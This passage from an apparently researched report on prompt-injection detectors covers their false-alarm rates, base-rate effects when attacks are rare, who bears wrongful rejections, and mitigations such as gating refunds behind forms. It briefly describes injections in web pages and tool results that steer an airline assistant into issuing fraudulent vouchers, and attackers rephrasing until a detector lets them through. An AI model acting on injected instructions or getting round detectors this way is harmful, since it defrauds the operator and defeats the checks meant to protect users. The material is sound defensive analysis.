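| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

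Li and Liu trained the detector InjecGuard to avoid over-defense, and PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input that Liu scored. PIGuard still flagged, with the highest possible score, a plain confirmation that a password update had succeeded. A detector trained to tolerate suspicious words can evidently still flag harmless text because its format is unfamiliar.

False alarm rates on ordinary prose didn't predict those in τ-bench either. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails but would have blocked four out of five τ-bench tasks. However, detectors that flagged many results in one environment tended to flag many in the other, so a trial on the airline's own booking records should predict false alarms fairly well.

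The best detectors kept their error rates low while still catching attacks. When Liu set each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of harmless results, Horizon-Labs caught 82% of injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. These attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the detector would do better.

### When attacks are rare

Even a small error rate causes many false rejections when nearly all messages are honest. Suppose the airline receives a million messages, of which 0.1% are hostile. Its check catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest:

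- Of the 1,000 hostile messages, it stops 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 honest messages, it rejects 9,990.
- It blocks 10,940 messages in total, and 950 of these, or about 9%, are hostile.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1% of messages were hostile, the same check would block 9,500 attacks and 9,900 honest messages, so about half the blocked messages would be hostile. To reach that proportion at the original attack rate, the airline would need a check that wrongly rejected fewer than one honest message in a thousand.

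Good test scores can hide this problem, because tests usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection, so half of the pages are hostile. They asked leading models to identify the injections and trained a small detector to do the same. The next table applies their results for HTML pages to a million pages, of which 0.1% are hostile. The numbers of attacks stopped are calculated from each model's accuracy and false-alarm rate.

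| Check | Attacks stopped, of 1,000 | Harmless pages blocked | Hostile share of what it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 965 | 143,000 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 801 | 40,300 | 2.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, the small detector | 980 | 13,500 | 6.8% |

GPT-6 Astra classified 91% of the pages in the balanced test correctly, but on this traffic it would block about 148 harmless pages for every attack it stopped. The harmless pages in the test may be harder to classify than average, since most of the test's pages came from a browser agent's traffic that a filter had already flagged as suspicious. The small detector also had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection.

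A check can be worth having even if most of the messages it rejects are honest. The airline's check rejects about 10.5 honest messages for each attack it stops, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack costs more than about 10.5 times as much as a false rejection. If an attack produces a fraudulent $500 voucher and a false rejection takes $5 of staff time, the attack costs 100 times as much, and the check easily pays for itself. The check may not be worthwhile if an attack would only produce an embarrassing sentence.

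### Who bears the costs

An average error rate also doesn't show how unevenly errors are spread among users. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of messages at random, a customer who sent five would have about a 5% chance of at least one rejection. But errors usually stem from something about the customer, such as their name, dialect or way of typing, so the same 1% could mean that one customer in a hundred can never get a message through.

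Speakers of less common languages lose the most. A list of allowed languages shuts them out entirely, and a strict character rule can damage emoji and text in Indic scripts. A language list also goes out of date. OpenAI reports that among languages with at least a million ChatGPT users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the fastest-growing shares of users between July 2023 and June 2026.

Average usage understates what people who rely on speech or images lose. Only 0.23% of the prompts that Basmov and colleagues collected clearly took audio and returned text, but banning audio may make the assistant unusable for a passenger who can't see the keyboard or can't read well. Demand also varies by country. In Brazil and Colombia, more than one in ten ChatGPT messages involve images or other media.

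A ban on code would have little effect on most airline customers, but in a general assistant it would hurt programmers. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) reports that people in India ask coding questions at nearly three times the global median rate. Programmers can also have trouble with detectors that aren't supposed to block code. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 9.8% of the introductory files of software projects, about eight times its rate for business emails.

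Perplexity filters are the main risk for people who misspell words, because a single extra letter can be enough to get an input rejected. This group includes many people with dyslexia and people writing in a second language, who may not be able to find and correct the error.

### Whether users leave

There is little direct evidence that people abandon a service because it restricts the form of their input. The closest evidence concerns restrictions on content. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay, such as interactive fiction, made up about 52% of the tokens that OpenRouter's users sent through open models, whose weights anyone can download. They attribute this partly to open models' weaker content filters. Between May and late 2025, the share of roleplay that went to proprietary models fell from about 70% to 42%.

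This is consistent with users leaving for models that refuse less, but it doesn't prove that they did. The researchers had no access to the conversations or to users' reasons, and open models also tend to be cheaper and easier to customize.

People seem to choose chatbots that suit the task. Yan and colleagues found that 63% of requests on Perplexity, which specializes in search, were for information, compared with 34% on ChatGPT. An airline's customers can't use another company's assistant to find their bags, but they can phone, which costs the airline more. A customer who isn't allowed to write in Portuguese might also paste the complaint into an outside translation service, which could change its meaning and would give another company the booking details.

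### What different applications can afford

Whether an input is legitimate depends on what the application is for. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) note that a security agent may have to analyze text containing a prompt injection, while a travel-planning agent has no reason to follow it. They gave a classifier a structured description of each agent's purpose, tools and limits, and had it sort requests into four classes. Its average F1 score was 79%, up from 45% with the agent's raw configuration. For harmless requests outside the agent's job, the score rose from 8% to 76%. The agents and requests were synthetic, so real ones may be harder to classify.

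The same reasoning applies to restrictions on form.

| Application | What it can usually restrict | What it would lose by going further |
|---|---|---|
| Booking form | Everything outside a fixed schema | Very little, if staff handle unusual requests |
| Support assistant | Code, encoded text and languages its customers don't use | Photos of damage, and problems that no list anticipates |
| Coding agent | Audio, and perhaps images | Most of its usefulness, if it rejects code, error messages or bug reports |
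| General chatbot | Invisible characters with no function, and extreme lengths | Whole groups of users and kinds of task |

An airline's booking form can be strict because the airline already knows every field it needs. Passengers with an unusual request, such as a seat for a cello, can phone the airline. A general chatbot has no such list of expected inputs, so nearly every restriction removes something that many people use.

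Many applications fall between these extremes because they perform one fixed task on varying material. Basmov and colleagues found that developers had written the task into the prompt in 30% of cases and accepted it as input in the other 70%. But when a prompt included supporting material, such as a document, that material was an input 94% of the time. A tool that only summarizes contracts can therefore stop accepting typed instructions without its users losing anything, but it still has to accept the contracts.

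### Restricting less

Some false rejections are easy to avoid. Liu found that removing formatting code from the introductory files of software projects cut PIGuard's false alarm rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of its input. Labelling τ-bench's tool results correctly instead of as "other" cut Sheltron's false alarm rate on them from 85.6% to 4.4%. But these changes don't make a poor detector effective. Even after Liu removed the field names from the data, PIGuard caught only 3% of AgentDojo's injections when its cutoff was set to flag 1% of harmless results.

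The airline can also ask a customer to rephrase a message instead of rejecting it outright, though this takes the customer some extra effort. It works best when the customer can see what to change, such as a pasted block of code. If a detector reacts to hidden patterns, the airline can't tell the customer what to change. Attackers can rephrase too, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker would succeed about 10% of the time with two attempts and 40% with ten. The assistant should therefore pass the conversation to staff after a second rejection.

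Another option is to rewrite the request. Copty and colleagues tested a system that turns a message into a request the agent is allowed to carry out, removes conflicting instructions, and blocks the message only if no acceptable version exists. It protected the agent in 85% of cases, compared with 78% for DataFilter, an earlier filter, and was about as useful on legitimate requests. The researchers judged simulated responses, so the test doesn't show how customers would react to having their requests changed.

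The most promising partial measure is to apply the strictest rules only where a message can lead to a risky action. An airline, for example, could let customers ask about delays and baggage rules in free text but issue vouchers and refunds only through a form. The program that processes the form must use only the form's fields and the booking record, because the earlier chat might contain a prompt injection.

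The same approach makes a detector more useful. Suppose that 50,000 of the airline's million messages lead to a voucher or refund, and that these include all 1,000 hostile ones. If the airline runs its check only when the assistant is about to take one of these actions, it still stops 950 attacks but rejects only 490 honest messages instead of 9,990. About 66% of what it blocks is then hostile, although the check is no more accurate. This benefit depends on attackers wanting vouchers or refunds, because the check would never run on a jailbreak meant only to make the assistant write something offensive.
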